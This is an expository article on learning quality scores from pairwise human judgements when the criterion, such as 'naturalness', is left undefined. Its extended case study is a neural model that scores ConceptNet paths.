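# Learning a quality score from pairwise human judgements when the criterion is left undefined

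## What it means to leave the criterion undefined

One way to measure quality is to show people two items at a time, ask which is better, and calculate a score for every item from many such choices. Researchers have used this method on handwriting, school essays, clips of simulated robots and the output of language models. Often they name the property they care about in a word or two, without giving a definition or checklist.

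In *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness*, Zhou, Schockaert and Shah (2019) asked paid volunteers online which of two chains of association was more natural, without telling them what "natural" meant. The chains came from ConceptNet, a large network of everyday concepts joined by labelled links. Two ConceptNet chains, for example, connect "lead" to "poison". In one, "lead" is a synonym of "take", "take" is distinct from "give", and "give" is related to "poison". In the other, "lead" has the property "toxic", "toxic" is related to "lethal", and "lethal" is related to "poison". Choosing the more natural chain is quick, but it is much harder to write down a rule that would make the same judgement across thousands of other chains.

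The method has few parts. Annotators (writers on education call them judges) compare the items, and their choices are all the data there is. Behind the choices the researcher assumes a latent score, a number for each item that nobody observes directly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, under which an annotator picks item 1 over item 2 with probability

exp(m1) / (exp(m1) + exp(m2)),

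where m1 and m2 are the latent scores of the two items. Only the difference between them matters. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, give a fictional case: a student with a score of 1.65 beats one with a score of −0.72 in 91% of comparisons, but beats one with a score of 1.54 in only 53%. In education the work usually ends once every essay has its score. Zhou and colleagues went a step further and trained a neural network to compute the score from the item itself, so that it could also score chains no annotator had seen.

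People differ in how natural a chain has to be before they call it natural, and one person's threshold can drop after a long run of bad chains. These differences affect marks out of ten but not a choice between two chains. That choice still depends on what the person takes "natural" to mean.

### From lifted weights to reward models

*A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927 by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, set out how to build a scale from comparisons. Thurstone started from the fact that someone who compares the same two weights many times will not always call the same one heavier. The proportion of times that one weight is judged heavier then gives the distance between the two on a scale of perceived heaviness. The method does not require a physical quantity, and Thurstone also applied it to the excellence of handwriting and children's drawings. He later called the unit of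 measurement "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but pointed out that the data can still be checked for internal consistency. For example, if A narrowly beats B and B narrowly beats C, A should beat C by a wider margin.

Thurstone's first requirement was that the experimenter specify what people are to compare. An undefined criterion barely meets it, because the annotators get only a word, such as "excellence" or "natural", and supply the meaning themselves. Thurstone was also less confident about groups than about a single observer. For handwriting or English composition, he thought it safe to pool many people's judgements only if the group was not split by prejudices about particular elements of the specimen. This condition matters a great deal when nobody has told the group which elements count.

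The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the rule given above in 1952. British exam boards later used paired comparisons to check whether different boards set comparable standards. Pollitt (2004), in *Let's stop marking exams*, proposed dropping marks altogether. Examiners would look at two scripts and report which was "better", with no mark scheme. He reports that many examiners began with grave doubts, but nearly all of them produced satisfactory results. Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, dates marking itself back little more than two centuries, to universities that had to cope with growing numbers of graduates.

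Machine learning researchers adopted the same rule for a different reason. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game, and fitted a Bradley-Terry score to their choices. They then used the score as the reward for training the system that controlled the robot or played the game. A model that supplies the reward in this way is called a reward model, and developers now also use reward models to train language models. The contractors who compared the clips in the 2017 experiments received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, so the criterion was not entirely undefined.

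### Three ways to score the same two texts

In *Measuring Conceptual Understanding Using Comparative Judgement*, Bisson, Gilmore and colleagues asked undergraduates to explain what a derivative is to someone who had never encountered one. The following two student answers are invented.

Answer A: "The derivative is the limit of the difference quotient. The derivative of x² is 2x and the derivative of x³ is 3x²."

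Answer B: "A derivative is how fast something is changing right now. A speedometer shows one."

The easiest way to score them is to compute indicators, which are measurable features the researcher picks in advance as signs of quality. Length and the number of textbook terms would be obvious choices. Answer A has 22 words and B has 14, and A contains "limit" and "difference quotient", so A scores higher. A computer can score a million answers this way and get the same result every time. But this approach can also produce serious errors that no person would make. For "lead" and "poison", one standard indicator method ranks the chain through "take" and "give" above every other.

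A rubric is a written list of criteria with points, and an annotator scores each answer against it separately. Suppose it gives one point for a formal definition, one for a worked example in symbols, and one for the idea of a rate of change. Answer A earns the first two points and B earns the third. The annotator still exercises some judgement, but the rubric's author has already decided what counts and how much. If the rate of change had been worth two points, the answers would have tied. English exam boards typically mark essays this way, with separate marks for separate features, according to *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering*.

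Without a definition, annotators compare two answers, A and B, and choose the one they think shows better understanding. If seven out of ten mathematicians choose B, its score under the Bradley-Terry rule is about 0.85 higher than A's. The score is the same whether the seven thought that a student could copy out A from memory but had to grasp the idea to write B, or just found B easier to read. The annotators therefore decide what counts as better understanding, and the researcher may not find out what they decided until afterwards, or may never find out.

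Jones and Davies take this opacity seriously as an objection. They reply that software can ask judges for a comment with each choice, and they defend "know it when you see it" as a legitimate form of expertise. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* conjectures that comparative judgement is only multiple marking with a very simple mark scheme and "fancy statistics". The conjecture has some merit, since "Which is better?" is in effect a rubric with one line. If it holds, consistent scores are due mostly to the number of judgements per script and the statistical model, and a researcher could have had both while still using marks.

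### Reasons for leaving it open

The most common argument for leaving the criterion undefined is that people can recognise the property but cannot state it. Bisson and colleagues call conceptual understanding "nebulous". Experts can recognise it, but a rubric that captures a literal definition may miss what they mean by it. Free-form answers also vary in ways that a rubric's author will not foresee. Christiano and colleagues had the same difficulty with machines. It is unclear how to express "scramble an egg" as a formula over a robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation may reward unwanted behaviour. They instead trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human comparisons.

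Pollitt argues that adding up points fails to capture quality, and offers some evidence from exam grading. When senior examiners meet to set the lowest total that earns a grade A, they judge some scripts at or above that total unworthy of the grade and some below it good enough. Pollitt's conclusion follows only if the examiners' overall impression is a better guide to quality than the total, which is more or less the point in dispute.

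Zhou and colleagues kept the term vague for a different reason. A definition would have steered annotators towards the features the researchers had already thought of. If researchers tell annotators that natural chains are short, the trained model will learn that rule, which the researchers could have written down without paying for judgements. The vague term also made the task easier, because people hired online are more likely to understand "natural" than "semantic coherence".

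Bisson and colleagues ran a small test of how much a definition steers judges in practice. They divided thirty mathematics PhD students into three groups of ten and gave one group notes on what makes a good explanation of a derivative. The scores from the two groups without notes correlated at 0.90. The scores from the group with notes correlated with theirs at 0.85 and 0.80, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The notes changed little, so experts did not need the definition, but it would not have done much harm either. With forty answers and ten judges per group, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

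Zhou and colleagues also cite their purpose, which was to weed out nonsensical chains for any use rather than to pick the best chains for one application. Without an application in mind, they could not see what further guidance would mean. This seems the weakest of their reasons, because a researcher's lack of a definition does not show that there is one general quality for annotators to perceive. For example, a chain that helps solve analogies might be useless to a household robot.

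### Consistent scores and correct scores

The basic worry is that the method can produce stable scores that measure the wrong thing. In educational measurement, the construct is the property the researcher wants to measure, such as understanding of derivatives. Reliability is how closely the scores would match if the procedure were repeated with other annotators or other pairs. Validity is how well the scores reflect the construct rather than something else, such as neat handwriting.

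Reliability is easy to estimate. The researcher splits the annotators into two halves at random, fits scores to each half's judgements, and correlates the two sets. In the derivative study the average correlation between halves was 0.87, which is high. Validity is much harder to estimate. When Bisson and colleagues compared the scores from the same study with an established multiple-choice test of calculus concepts, the correlation was only 0.09. They blame the test, whose items barely correlated with one another, and the comparative scores did correlate moderately with the students' earlier mathematics grades (0.44) and with their marks on the course (0.37). That defence is reasonable, but the 0.87 doesn't support it, because thirty judges who all rewarded fluent prose could have agreed just as well.

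Adding annotators does not remove a bias they all share. It helps only when their biases differ, as when one mathematician favours formal notation and another favours diagrams, because such preferences tend to cancel out. Pollitt concedes that statistical checks can expose a bias only if the judges do not all share it equally. He also reports that, in an early study, untrained judges attended to a few features of a performance, and that these features changed from one level of the scale to another. A single score may therefore measure different qualities near the bottom and top of the scale.

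One option is to define the construct as whatever the relevant experts respond to. Bisson and colleagues come close to this when they write that a concept is defined by how expert practitioners perceive, understand and use it. On a strict reading, experts could never be wrong as a body, and validity would depend only on choosing the right experts. But Bisson and colleagues also list neatness, literacy and quantity of writing as things that might sway most of the judges at once, so they do think most judges could be wrong together.

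### Open by design and open by neglect

Researchers can also leave a criterion undefined without deciding to. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that most labelled language data came about this way. They recommend that researchers choose between a descriptive dataset, in which annotators apply their own views and the labels record how those views differ, and a prescriptive one, in which all annotators apply a single view set out in guidelines. Data collected without this choice neither captures a range of beliefs nor reflects one consistently.

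Their experiment suggests that the middle ground is easy to land in by accident. Sixty annotators in three groups of twenty labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. (They judged one post at a time, so an undefined criterion does not require pairs.)

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
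| A question about "the criteria for hate speech", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Annotators given the short definition disagreed about as much as those asked for their personal feelings, and on much the same posts. A researcher who relies on a one-sentence definition to fix the criterion has therefore probably collected personal opinions. The PhD students agreed closely to begin with, while the people labelling hate speech did not, which helps explain why guidance hardly changed the students' judgements.

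By this standard, Zhou and colleagues left their criterion open by design, since they gave reasons for the vagueness and chose a statistical model that assumes annotators will disagree. But their procedure only partly fits the descriptive approach. Röttger and colleagues warn that reducing varied beliefs to a single label defeats the purpose of collecting them, and a single latent score per item reduces them in the same way. When two annotators differ, the researcher also cannot easily tell whether they hold different views or one of them was careless. Reporting one number for an open question is defensible if the annotators interpret the question in roughly the same way. Otherwise, the number is an average over several criteria, and its value depends on who took part.

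## A complete example: scoring the naturalness of paths in a knowledge graph

Zhou and colleagues carried out every step of the method in one study, from choosing the question to trying the finished score on search queries and analogy puzzles. They used ConceptNet, a graph whose nodes are words and phrases and whose edges are labelled links such as "a dog has a tail". *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) lists the graph's sources as volunteers' statements of common sense, games that collect everyday facts, the online dictionary Wiktionary and several older databases. The version that Zhou and colleagues used had nearly 1 million concepts, nearly 3 million edges and 46 kinds of link.

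### Why ConceptNet needs a filter

A path is a chain of edges from one word to another. Paths matter because many words that people associate have no edge directly connecting them. For example, ConceptNet has no edge between "beach" and "sun", but it has a path between them through "sunbathing".

A path can be nonsense even when each of its edges is defensible. The bad path from "lead" to "poison" runs through "take" and "give". To lead people somewhere is to take them there, taking is distinct from giving, and people sometimes give poison. But the path starts from the verb "lead", and the obvious connection to poison is through the metal. Speer and colleagues gave "lead" one node for all its meanings because ambiguous words are easy to extract from ordinary text. A path can therefore start from the wrong meaning of a word or switch meanings halfway.

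The links are often loose. The generic link "RelatedTo" joins "tire" to "spare" and "exhaust", but also to "clothes" and "tier". Another link lists popcorn as a requirement for watching a movie. The number of paths between two words tends to grow exponentially with path length, so a few loose links can spoil many paths.

Most researchers who used ConceptNet avoided the problem by using only direct edges. Others wrote simple rules, such as a cap on path length or a preference for paths whose neighbouring words have similar meanings. Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge the paths instead of writing a more sophisticated rule.

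### Collecting the judgements

Zhou and colleagues asked annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, "which of the two paths is more natural?" They left "natural" undefined to avoid steering the annotators.

Pairs avoid the problem of shifting thresholds, but when two paths are equally natural, or equally bad, the annotator still has to pick one and might pick the other next time. Zhou and colleagues treated each answer as a random draw, with the Bradley-Terry model giving the probabilities. They cite a framework that traces disagreement among crowd workers to careless participants, ambiguous material and ambiguous labels. Screening was meant to deal with carelessness, and they left both kinds of ambiguity to the statistical model. That model cannot distinguish a toss-up between equal paths from a real difference of opinion about what "natural" means,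 because both make the answers less predictable.

Each questionnaire had 73 pairs. Sixty contained ordinary ConceptNet paths, and the other 13 were screening pairs, each with an obviously good path and an obviously bad one. One good path linked "email" to "telephone" because people use both for communication. One bad path, which a program built from random words and links, ran from "beautiful" through "other" and "them" to "rug". The researchers kept a questionnaire only if all 13 screening answers were correct.

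Someone guessing would pass about once in 8,000 attempts, so the screen must have removed nearly everyone who clicked at random. But an honest worker who gets each screening pair right 95% of the time would also fail about half the time. Zhou and colleagues report around 1,500 valid questionnaires, which gave them about 90,000 pairs, but not how many questionnaires they threw out.

The screen also reintroduced some of the researchers' own idea of naturalness. They wrote the good paths by hand and meant them to be "very natural and straightforward", so an annotator's other 60 answers counted only if the annotator agreed with them 13 times. The effect is probably small, since random words are unnatural under almost any reading of "natural". Still, the study's claim that people largely share a sense of naturalness applies only to people who passed the screen.

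Each pair normally went to one annotator, which covers the most paths for a fixed budget. If 16 people had judged every pair, the same 90,000 answers would have covered only about 5,600 pairs. But one answer cannot show whether the choice was obvious or close. The researchers relied on the network to learn this from many similar pairs, and collected a separate sample of 59 questions with 16 answers each to measure disagreement.

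They built three sets of paths:

- **Science words.** A random walk through ConceptNet from "science" collected 100 elementary-school nouns. Paths of up to four words among them supplied 40,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs.
- **Money words.** A similar walk from "money" collected 100 different nouns. These supplied 500 pairs, for testing only.
- **Open vocabulary.** From 3,887 common nouns, verbs and adjectives, the researchers sampled 80,000 paths of up to five words and made 20,000 training pairs and 20,000 test pairs.

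In the science set, each training path took part in ten comparisons on average. In the open-vocabulary set the average was one, which is far too few to score a path by its own wins and losses. The network can still learn from such data because it scores features that many paths share.

### How the network scores a path

For each word in a path, the network receives the word's frequency, its number of neighbours in ConceptNet, and its embedding, which is a list of up to 300 numbers computed from the words that appear near it in a huge collection of web text. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. For each edge, the network receives the similarity of the two linked words' embeddings, the kind of link, its direction, and the source from which ConceptNet took it.

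Words and edges also have a "sense score", which Zhou and colleagues designed to catch switches of meaning. In a path from "knowledge" through "book" to "restaurant", "book" means something you read when paired with "knowledge" but means "reserve" when paired with "restaurant". To score the word, a program picks the single dictionary sense of "book" that best fits both neighbours together. It then divides that fit by the total it could have reached with a separate sense for each neighbour.

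Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reading sense fits "knowledge" at 0.6 and "restaurant" at 0.2, and the reserving sense fits them at 0.1 and 0.5. The reading sense has the higher total, 0.8. Choosing the best sense for each neighbour separately would give 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the score is 0.8 / 1.1, or about 0.73. If the same sense fitted both neighbours best, the score would be 1.

The network converts the inputs for each word and each edge into a code, a list of numbers of fixed length. A path of four words becomes seven codes (word, edge, word and so on), which go in order into a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM processes a sequence one element at a time, updating a running state. Learned "gates" control how much of the old state it keeps and how much of the new element it adds. The state after the last word summarizes the whole path in at most 20 numbers. Zhou and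 colleagues chose an LSTM because it can handle paths of different lengths.

A final layer turns the summary into a single number, the naturalness score. The network scores both paths in a pair with the same weights, and a softmax turns the two scores into the probability that an annotator picks each path. With two items, softmax is the same as the Bradley-Terry rule. If one path scores 1.2 and the other 0.4, the probability that an annotator picks the first is 0.69.

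Training adjusts the weights to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the annotator's choice. In the example, it is 0.37 if the annotator picked the higher-scoring path and 1.17 if not. Zhou and colleagues also prove that this procedure recovers the latent scores up to a constant.

### How well the score predicts choices

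The researchers compared the learned score with four indicators that earlier work had used or suggested. Adjacent-word similarity is the average embedding similarity between linked words in a path. Path length favours shorter paths. Source-target similarity compares only the first and last words, and resource flow favours paths with fewer branches leading off them. Each figure below is the share of test pairs in which the annotator chose the path with the better score.

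| Test set | Learned score (best version) | Adjacent-word similarity | Path length | Source-target similarity | Resource flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science words | 68.2% | 58.0% | not tested | 53.4% | 51.6% |
| Money words, after training on science words | 65.5% | 55.9% | not tested | 53.9% | 52.5% |
| Open vocabulary | 67.9% | 57.5% | 55.8% | 52.3% | 46.8% |

A score of 68% is close to the estimated maximum. Guessing gives 50%, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that a perfect predictor would reach only 70.1% because annotators disagree. The indicators did surprisingly badly. On open vocabulary, resource flow scored below 50%, meaning that annotators tended to prefer the paths it ranked lower. With 20,000 pairs, this is very unlikely to be chance.

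The figures for the learned score are the best test results among about 25 versions of the network, which differed in the size of the embeddings and of the path summary. Picking the best test result overstates the method's accuracy a little. On open vocabulary, the second-best version reached 65.8%, about two points below the best. The worst reached 60.5% and still beat every indicator, so the learned score's advantage over them doesn't depend on which version is chosen.

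The money words are the harder test, because none of them appear in the training data. A version of the network that received only a tag identifying each word, instead of its embedding, still reached 67.9% on science words. Some of the success on science words may therefore come from memorising which of the 100 words annotators liked, which would not help with money words. The version that transferred best used embeddings reduced to two numbers per word. Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger embeddings let the network fit the science vocabulary too closely. With 500 test pairs, each money figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the drop from 68.2% to 65.5% could be chance.

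The learned model uses indicators too, so the table doesn't simply compare human judgement with indicators. Adjacent-word similarity is one of the model's inputs, the number of neighbours is close to what resource flow measures, and an LSTM can detect the length of a path. The judgements determine the weight of each input and how the inputs combine. It would have been useful to also test a plain weighted sum of the four indicators, with weights fitted to the same judgements. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the ten-point advantage comes from asking people and how much from using a neural network with many more inputs.

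### Which inputs the network needs

To see which inputs mattered, the researchers retrained the open-vocabulary network with some of them missing. Their paper, *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality* (2019), gives these accuracies:

| Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All inputs | 67.9% |
| Without similarity of linked words | 63.5% |
| Without word embeddings | 65.4% |
| Without either kind of sense score | 66.9% |
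| Without number of neighbours | 67.1% |
| Without source of the edge | 67.2% |
| Without kind of link | 67.3% |
| Without word frequency | 67.3% |
| Without direction of the link | 67.8% |
| Edge inputs only | 63.7% |
| Word inputs only | 61.6% |

The best hand-chosen indicator is based on the similarity of linked words, which is also the input whose removal hurts the network's performance most. The network could in principle compute this similarity from the embeddings, but it evidently didn't compute it well enough.

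More surprisingly, removing the labels that give each link's type lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Without these labels a path is just a list of associated words, and one would expect it to matter whether "lead" *is* toxic or is merely "related to" something toxic. Perhaps annotators mostly looked at the words, or the other inputs made up for the missing labels. Differences this small are hard to interpret anyway, since changing only the size of the network changed its accuracy by more.

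Zhou and colleagues also show which paths the network ranked highest between "health" and "computer". Adjacent-word similarity favoured dull routes through "care", and path length favoured vague ones through "system" or "level". The network's top-ranked path went from "health" to its opposite "disease", then to "virus" as a cause of disease, and then to "computer" as a place where a virus might be. The researchers praise the variety of its concepts and the smoothness of its transitions, but the path relies on two different meanings of "virus". The sense scores were meant to penalise such switches. People may well still find the path natural, which would mean that naturalness is not the same as consistent meaning.

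The researchers also scored 120,000 random paths and looked at those where the scores from the network and from adjacent-word similarity differed most. The network gave high scores to paths such as "food", "hechsher", "kashrut", "law" (a hechsher certifies food under kashrut, the Jewish dietary laws). Adjacent-word similarity gave high scores to paths such as "bee", "a", "after", "attack". The researchers attribute these scores to very common words, whose embeddings are close to those of many other words. The examples are convincing, but there are few of them, and the researchers did not ask annotators to judge them.

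### Testing whether naturalness is useful

All the accuracy figures measure agreement with annotators. Zhou and colleagues ran three further tests of whether natural paths are also more useful.

One test used pairs of words that have both a path and a direct edge between them. If A is a kind of B and B has C, then A should have C, so the direct edge should say "has". A sequence of links that usually goes with the same direct edge suggests a coherent path, and one that goes with many different direct edges suggests noise. The researchers measured this variety with entropy:

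entropy = −Σ p ln(p),

where p is the share of each kind of direct edge among paths with the same sequence of links. A 9-to-1 split between two kinds gives 0.33 and an even split gives 0.69. They averaged the entropy over all sequences, giving more weight to the common ones. Among 126,600 paths, the most natural ones had lower average entropy than those chosen by adjacent-word similarity or at random, however many paths the researchers kept.

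This test has plenty of data and doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the paths. Its weakness is that any sequence of links occurring only once has zero entropy. A method that picks more varied sequences will therefore have lower average entropy, whether or not its paths make more sense. In the "health" and "computer" example, the network's paths used more varied links than those chosen by length. This could explain some of the network's advantage, and comparison with a random selection of the same size doesn't rule that out.

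The search test used a standard collection of 250 queries and about 260,000 documents. The researchers picked the 44 hard queries for which a simple search engine found nothing relevant in its first ten results. For a query such as "drug crime organization", they found paths between each pair of words and added the words on the best paths to the query. The best results came from putting shorter paths first and using naturalness only to order paths of equal length. This makes sense because a long path can be natural and still lead away from what the person was searching for. Naturalness therefore added something to path length, which is an indicator anyone could have written down. With 44 queries, the top-ten lists have only 440 places in total, so four or five documents are enough to change precision by a percentage point.

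The analogy test is too small to support strong conclusions. The task in each of its 85 multiple-choice questions was to find the pair of words with the same relation as a given pair. For example, "apple" and "fruit" match "dog" and "animal". For 74 of the questions, ConceptNet had a direct edge between the two words of the given pair, and using direct edges alone worked best. Naturalness could help only with the other 11. The researchers got the best results on those by keeping the 30% most natural paths, but one question changes the score by nine percentage points, and they chose the 30% cut-off by testing different ones on the same 11 questions.

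*Data-driven path filtering in ConceptNet* (Zhou, 2019), a master's thesis on the same work, describes the method as substantially better than existing rules at finding meaningful paths "in various applications". There is strong evidence that the method predicts annotators' choices better. The search test is encouraging evidence that it also helps in applications, but the analogy test provides almost none.

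Kumar and Schockaert (2023) later provided better evidence on analogies, though for a different method. *Solving Hard Analogy Questions with Relation Embedding Chains* replaces ConceptNet's link labels with embeddings of the relation between two words and tests the result on seven sets of questions. On the hardest questions, comparing two-step paths raised average accuracy from 31.1%, using embeddings of the direct relation alone, to 44.5%. This supports the idea that paths help when the direct connection is weak, but it isn't evidence for the naturalness score, which they cite but did not use as a filter. They write that longer ConceptNet paths are often too noisy to be useful, and they allow only one intermediate word.

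Kumar and Schockaert still needed a way to tell whether two words have a clear relationship of any kind, a criterion nearly as open as naturalness. They had GPT-4 write about 11,000 pairs of related words, corrupted these to make unrelated pairs, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish related pairs from unrelated ones. Four years earlier, Schockaert and his co-authors had paid people for similar training data.

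### A model of its time

An LSTM with fixed word embeddings was a reasonable choice in 2019, but few people would start there now. A pretrained language model can take the whole path as text and use the context to tell the metal from the verb, which makes a hand-built sense score much less necessary. Researchers soon began using language models to generate paths too. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained one to write new paths between two concepts, partly because ConceptNet lacks many useful ones. *CO-NNECT* (2021) uses language models trained on ConceptNet's links to predict paths that state the implicit knowledge connecting two sentences.

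Choosing among existing paths was still a problem in 2022, when *Cross-Domain Aspect Extraction using Transformers Augmented with Knowledge Graphs* described it as the main challenge in using ConceptNet. The paper lists models of naturalness as one approach, alongside length limits and embedding similarity.

More recent systems for answering questions from knowledge graphs have changed the criterion as well as the network. *RJE* (2025) still gives each path a single score, but its language model receives both the question and the path, and in training a path counts as good if it contains a correct answer. This defines the criterion fully and makes human judgements of the paths unnecessary. *Search-on-Graph* (2025) replaces the separate scorer with a large language model that chooses which link to follow at each step, on the grounds that separate scorers use criteria "only weakly connected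 to the reasoning requirements". *VISPATH* (2026), which answers questions about images, combines the two approaches. It scores paths for relevance, has a language model pick the ones that make sense as complete chains of reasoning, and uses the scores if the language model picks none.

The objection in *Search-on-Graph* applies especially to naturalness, which Zhou and colleagues deliberately kept independent of any task. If the system already has a question, a path's relevance to that question is the better criterion, as the search test suggested. A general score is still useful when there is no question yet, for instance to remove nonsense from a graph before anyone uses it.

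## Wording the question and choosing annotators and pairs

Zhou and colleagues asked which path was "more natural" without defining the term. They could have asked a more open question, such as "which is better?", or narrowed theirs with a short explanation or a list of criteria. The wording can change which item wins.

Reply 1: "The museum is two streets north of the station. It opens at nine."

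Reply 2: "Oh, the museum? Just, um, go up past the station, you can't miss it."

| Question | Likely choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | Reply 1 | A visitor could follow it |
| Which is more natural? | Reply 2 | It sounds like someone talking |
| Which is more natural, meaning grammatical and free of errors? | Reply 1 | Reply 2 has an "um" and runs two sentences together |
| Which has more everyday words, contractions and friendliness? | Reply 2 | It has more of all three |

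The last two questions are both attempts to define "natural", and they give opposite results.

Some descriptions of a criterion add almost nothing to its name. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) gives four descriptions of fluency, and the barest is "whether the target is fluent". The more detailed ones mention misspellings, tense errors and repetition, and one lists complex sentence structure as a fault. The instructions in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) tell annotators that simple and complex English are equally valid. They also explain "quality" as how human-like, fluent and coherent a text is, but define only "fluent" and "coherent", so even this fairly long explanation leaves part of the criterion open.

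### A property or a preference

"Which is more natural?" is a question about the items that an annotator can get wrong, whereas "Which do you prefer?" is about the annotator's own preference, which they can hardly be wrong about. "Which is better?" could mean either. Someone might find the path from "lead" through "toxic" to "poison" more natural but prefer a stranger one because it is more fun.

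The choice of judges depends on whether the researcher is measuring a property or a preference. Judges of a property, such as understanding of derivatives, must be able to recognise it. If the researcher is measuring a preference, the judges should be a fair sample of the people whose preferences matter, and disagreement among them is part of the result.

In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) analyse text evaluation as a way of measuring preferences and point out that a system can win more than half of its comparisons and still be the one people would rather not use, if it occasionally fails badly. A single choice shows which text the annotator preferred but not how strongly.

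People asked to judge a property may also answer with their preference. *Comparative Judgement in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Hamilton, 2021) describes a study in which Jones and Alcock asked students which of two calculus answers showed "the better conceptual understanding". Because of a software limitation, 29 of the comparisons included the judging student's own answer. Students chose their own answer all 29 times, and the researchers discarded those judgements.

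### How much the wording changes the answers

Dall, Yamagishi and King (2014), in *Rating Naturalness in Speech Synthesis*, directly measured how the wording of the question affects ratings of speech. They played recordings of real people to 32 native English speakers, who rated each one from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (very natural). Half of the 120 recordings came from unscripted conversations and half from people reading aloud. One group rated how natural they found each sentence. For a second group, the researchers added the words "if you were having a conversation" to the question, and for a third, "if somebody was reading aloud".

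The read sentences came from sources such as news reports, so they also differed from the conversational ones in content. A second experiment, with 30 listeners, separated sound from content. A speaker read aloud transcripts of her own earlier conversation, which gave two recordings of the same words. The listeners also rated written sentences, some from transcripts of conversations and others from novels and news, while imagining them spoken.

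Each cell below gives the average rating for read or written material first, and for conversational material second.

| Context added to the question | Speech, different words | Speech, same words | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 / 4.23 | 2.79 / 4.29 | 3.36 / 3.72 |
| Conversation | 2.62 / 4.04 | 2.99 / 4.09 | 2.73 / 3.81 |
| Reading aloud | 3.67 / 3.74 | 3.36 / 4.07 | 3.76 / 3.07 |

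In the first experiment, the five words about reading aloud nearly removed a gap of 1.25 points. For text, the same change of context reversed the result. But when the recordings had the same words, the conversational one was rated higher under every instruction, though its lead fell from 1.50 points to 0.71. Listeners seem to have had a fairly firm idea of how natural speech sounds, but a much more flexible idea of which sentences are natural. Recordings rated without any context got scores close to those from the conversation group, so listeners apparently supplied their own context.

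These are ratings rather than pairwise judgements, but the gap between the two averages within each group is still informative, because generous raters would raise both. The comparison between groups is weaker, because each group had only about ten listeners and the significance tests treat their hundreds of ratings as independent. The reversal for text is still large enough to take seriously.

### Do undefined words make studies incomparable?

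If a few words can reverse a result, two studies of "naturalness" may not be measuring the same thing. Dall and colleagues found conflicting instructions in earlier work. Listeners in one speech synthesis competition were told to ignore grammar and content, while those in another study were asked whether a person was likely to have said the sentence "this way".

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 165 conference papers from 2000 to 2019 on programs that write text. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single criteria, and in 279 of these the paper did not define the criterion. The papers used 204 names for what Howcroft and colleagues counted as 71 distinct criteria. "Fluency" had 15 meanings and "naturalness" had six, including clarity and likeness to human writing. The names also overlap, and *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics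 Used for NLG Systems* (2020) gives "How natural is the English of the given sentence?" as a way to ask about fluency.

Evaluation criteria still vary. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort the criteria in 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025, and had to add six criteria to an existing scheme of 111.

The count of 15 meanings is uncertain because Howcroft and colleagues found that their own coders often disagreed about which criterion an evaluation measured. Agreement in their tests ranged from 0.12 to 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Howcroft and colleagues revised their guidelines again before the final count, but some of the 15 meanings may still reflect differences between coders. The disagreement also supports their complaint, since specialists who read the papers carefully often couldn't tell what the evaluations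 had measured.

A common objection to defining the criterion is that a definition can settle what the word means without capturing the property people are judging. *Automating Text Naturalness Evaluation of NLG Systems* (2020) describes naturalness as the likelihood that a text is natural or that a human wrote it. Other researchers could easily reuse the second half of that definition, but a text full of typing errors might then count as very natural. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) reports that annotators of machine translation almost never received a proper definition of fluency. Its own rubric leaves fluency out because a published definition overlapped with conciseness and grammaticality. Fluency may never have been a separate property, or the definition may have missed something else people notice when they call a text fluent.

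Much of the confusion comes from poor reporting, which is easier to fix. In 311 of the 478 evaluations, the paper didn't give the question that evaluators answered. Howcroft and colleagues recommend publishing both a definition and the exact text that participants see. A researcher with an undefined criterion can at least publish the text, and "which of the two paths is more natural?" is very easy to copy. Other annotators may understand the question differently, but only detailed guidelines are likely to prevent that, as in the hate speech experiment. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) notes that vague criteria can lower agreement and make results harder to reproduce, but that well-specified evaluations are costly.

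### Asking annotators to name the factors

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Naturalness of AI-Generated Images*, took nearly the opposite approach to the ConceptNet study by telling annotators what might make an image unnatural. Thirty participants each rated 6,049 images from 1 to 5 for overall naturalness, then for technical quality and for "rationality", meaning whether the scene makes sense. They also picked the main factor behind their technical and rationality ratings from separate lists of five. The technical factors included blur and contrast, and the rationality factors included layout and whether the objects could exist.

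Separate technical and rationality scores give the researcher an explanation of overall naturalness that a bare choice does not. A weighted sum of 0.145 times the technical score and 0.769 times the rationality score correlated at 0.97 with overall naturalness. Technical scores alone correlated at 0.86, probably because images with one kind of fault often have the other, so their small weight in the sum doesn't mean that technical faults hardly matter.

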